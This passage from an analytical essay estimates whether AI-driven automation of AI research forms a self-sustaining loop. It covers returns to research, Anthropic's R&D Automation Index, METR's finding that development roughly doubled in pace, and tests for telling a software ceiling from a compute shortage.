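The first term is the same ratio of growth rates that gives the historical estimates of r, except that research input here includes computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.

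For the third term they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. They assume that increasing algorithmic efficiency by some factor raises the score as much as increasing training computation by the same factor. In Epoch AI's data, a doubling of training computation goes with about 4.5 more points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

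The second term is hard to estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. Their rough figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time could not show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point, which makes the whole product about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

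Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and describes people's work, which is only one input to research. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to 2 to 4 per cent per point. Even the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code that each Anthropic engineer merges per day would come to only 13 per cent.

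However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, including one of tenfold a year that covers every kind of software improvement. At that rate, the returns to research would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, and the loop would already have crossed it. At the 1.5-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale, the threshold would be 42 per cent. Research input may also be growing faster than assumed, which would mean lower returns. OpenAI reported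 in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A second way to estimate the missing term gives a lower answer. Cunningham and colleagues count AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by a factor for their quality. Older estimates of how companies can trade training computation against running costs imply that one index point is worth roughly 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, a one per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort by one per cent multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. Reaching 15 per cent would then require companies to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers, and more than the whole budget at the 16 per cent estimate. Even the 9 per cent figure would require a share of 29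 to 58 per cent, while Cunningham and colleagues believe the true share is still low. Either the self-reported gains are too large or the older estimates undervalue smarter models, and both seem likely.

The calibration puts the loop below the threshold under its central assumptions, but its inputs are also consistent with a loop already above the threshold. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they rely on this calibration, so their statement is not independent evidence.

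No laboratory publishes what it spends on running AI for its own research, and Cunningham and colleagues count this among the most important gaps in the data. They also ask for total research spending, how it is split between staff and experiments, the computation that went into models since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The best evidence on the second term would be a randomised trial that gives some researchers a better model than others. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

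### What the laboratories measure themselves

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The company has since built an R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did not reach AL5 on any of it.

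Anthropic derives these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. It admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries a risk, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index also doesn't measure the strength of the loop. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Nor can the index be used to detect a ceiling on software, because it must level off as it nears 100 per cent even if software is improving faster than ever.

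Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In recent documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, Cunningham and colleagues find that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. If debugging holds back the rest of the work, the self-improvement loop is weaker than the optimisation results suggest. Tadepalli's capability returns describe this kind of limit.

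A more direct question is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain of around fortyfold, about ten times the gain it had observed. That estimate looks like an outlier. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, doubts both numbers. It would expect a doubling at about five times the speed of human work, and suggests that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, implies about eight. Davidson and Houlden's production model gives nine, assuming that α is 0.5, so that nine times the speed triples software progress, and that software supplies half of overall progress.

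By November, METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, gave an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR needed data on Anthropic's unreleased models to see the acceleration clearly, because the released models are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate.

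If overall progress has doubled in speed while computing power contributed as much as before, software is improving three times as fast. That is already within Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, although people still direct the work. But the doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing throughout. Growing inputs can speed up progress even when the product in Cunningham and colleagues' test is well below 1. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

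The effect of AI labour is hard to separate from other influences, even with access to internal data. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the Epoch index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. That change came before coding agents and roughly coincided with the first reasoning models. Similarly, *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos Preview's high score may come partly from the model's size, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returns to its trend. It also mentions a recalculation by the writer Ramez Naam that makes the jump look smaller, but suggests that the recalculation may contain errors.

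### Why a ceiling leaves little early trace

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, because its curves show no flattening so far. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. These observations provide some evidence about the next few doublings but very little about where the ceiling is.

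In the straight-line model, the distance to the ceiling has little effect on early progress. For example, two loops with r0 = 1.2 and p = 0.3 could have ceilings 44 and 88 doublings away. After eight doublings, which amount to a year of overall progress, the first runs at 1.14 times its starting speed and the second at 1.23 times, a difference of 8 per cent. With an initial speed-up of 8, they reach this point 83 and 81 days after full automation, so the company with the nearer ceiling would be two days behind.

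But in the loop with the nearer ceiling, r has already fallen to 0.98 and progress has just started to slow, while in the loop with the more distant ceiling, r is still 1.09 and progress keeps accelerating for nearly seven more doublings.

Higher returns make the problem worse. At r0 = 2.5, where the distance to the ceiling most affects the eventual peak, the two speeds differ by less than 4 per cent after eight doublings.

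Even with good data, an 8 per cent difference would have to be distinguished from the effect of a small error in the estimated starting returns. A loop with r0 = 1.14 and a ceiling 88 doublings away has the same speed after eight doublings as the loop with r0 = 1.2 and a ceiling 44 doublings away, and before that their speeds never differ by more than about 2 per cent. Estimates of r0 are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.14 from 1.2.

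METR's central estimate of 2, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The speeds of the two loops don't differ by that much until about the sixteenth doubling. The loop with the nearer ceiling reaches that doubling between five and six months after full automation, when it has covered more than a third of the distance to its ceiling and is slower than at the start. With better measurement, the company could tell the curves apart sooner, but still only after the peak.

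Early data can rule out a very near ceiling. If only eight doublings remained, speed would halve after six of them, and a company would almost certainly notice. Eight doublings without a slowdown would therefore be good evidence against a ceiling that close, but would barely help distinguish a ceiling 44 doublings away from one 88 doublings away.

### Telling a ceiling from a shortage of computing power

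When progress slows, its speed alone won't show why. A compute bottleneck and an efficiency ceiling can produce nearly the same curve for a year, but progress responds differently in each case when a company changes its inputs.

Suppose software has doubled ten times since full automation, with λ at 0.6. In the bottleneck model with ρ = −0.2, doubling the number of AI researchers would now speed up progress by 8 per cent, down from 22 per cent at the start, while doubling the computing power for experiments would speed it up by 39 per cent. In the ceiling model, either doubling would still speed up progress by 23 per cent, however close the ceiling is, because improvements have become harder to find whichever input is increased. A company could test both doublings on a small project at full automation and again some months later. A widening gap between the two speed-ups would indicate a shortage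 of computing power.

Budgets provide a rougher version of the same test. If a company spends well, the share of its budget that goes to AI labour should fall as experiments become the constraint. The hundredfold rise in this share at OpenAI therefore suggests that extra AI labour was still valuable there in mid-2026. But the share must have started below 1 per cent, so the rise is weak evidence of how much AI labour the company could use.

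Extra computing power can also help by allowing larger training runs, separately from its use in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as the training run is large enough to use them. On fixed chips, capability then stops rising, just as it would at a ceiling. A larger training run would raise it further, but more small experiments would not. To recognise this case, a company would have to vary the computing power for experiments and for training separately. The limit may not be permanent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept building larger runs, and that AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds.

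Progress can also slow because of the limits of the AI agents doing the research. METR tested agents on a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Without the human results, the plateau would have looked like the limit of the software. Comparing people and agents on the same problem is therefore a useful check while people can still contribute, though METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run.
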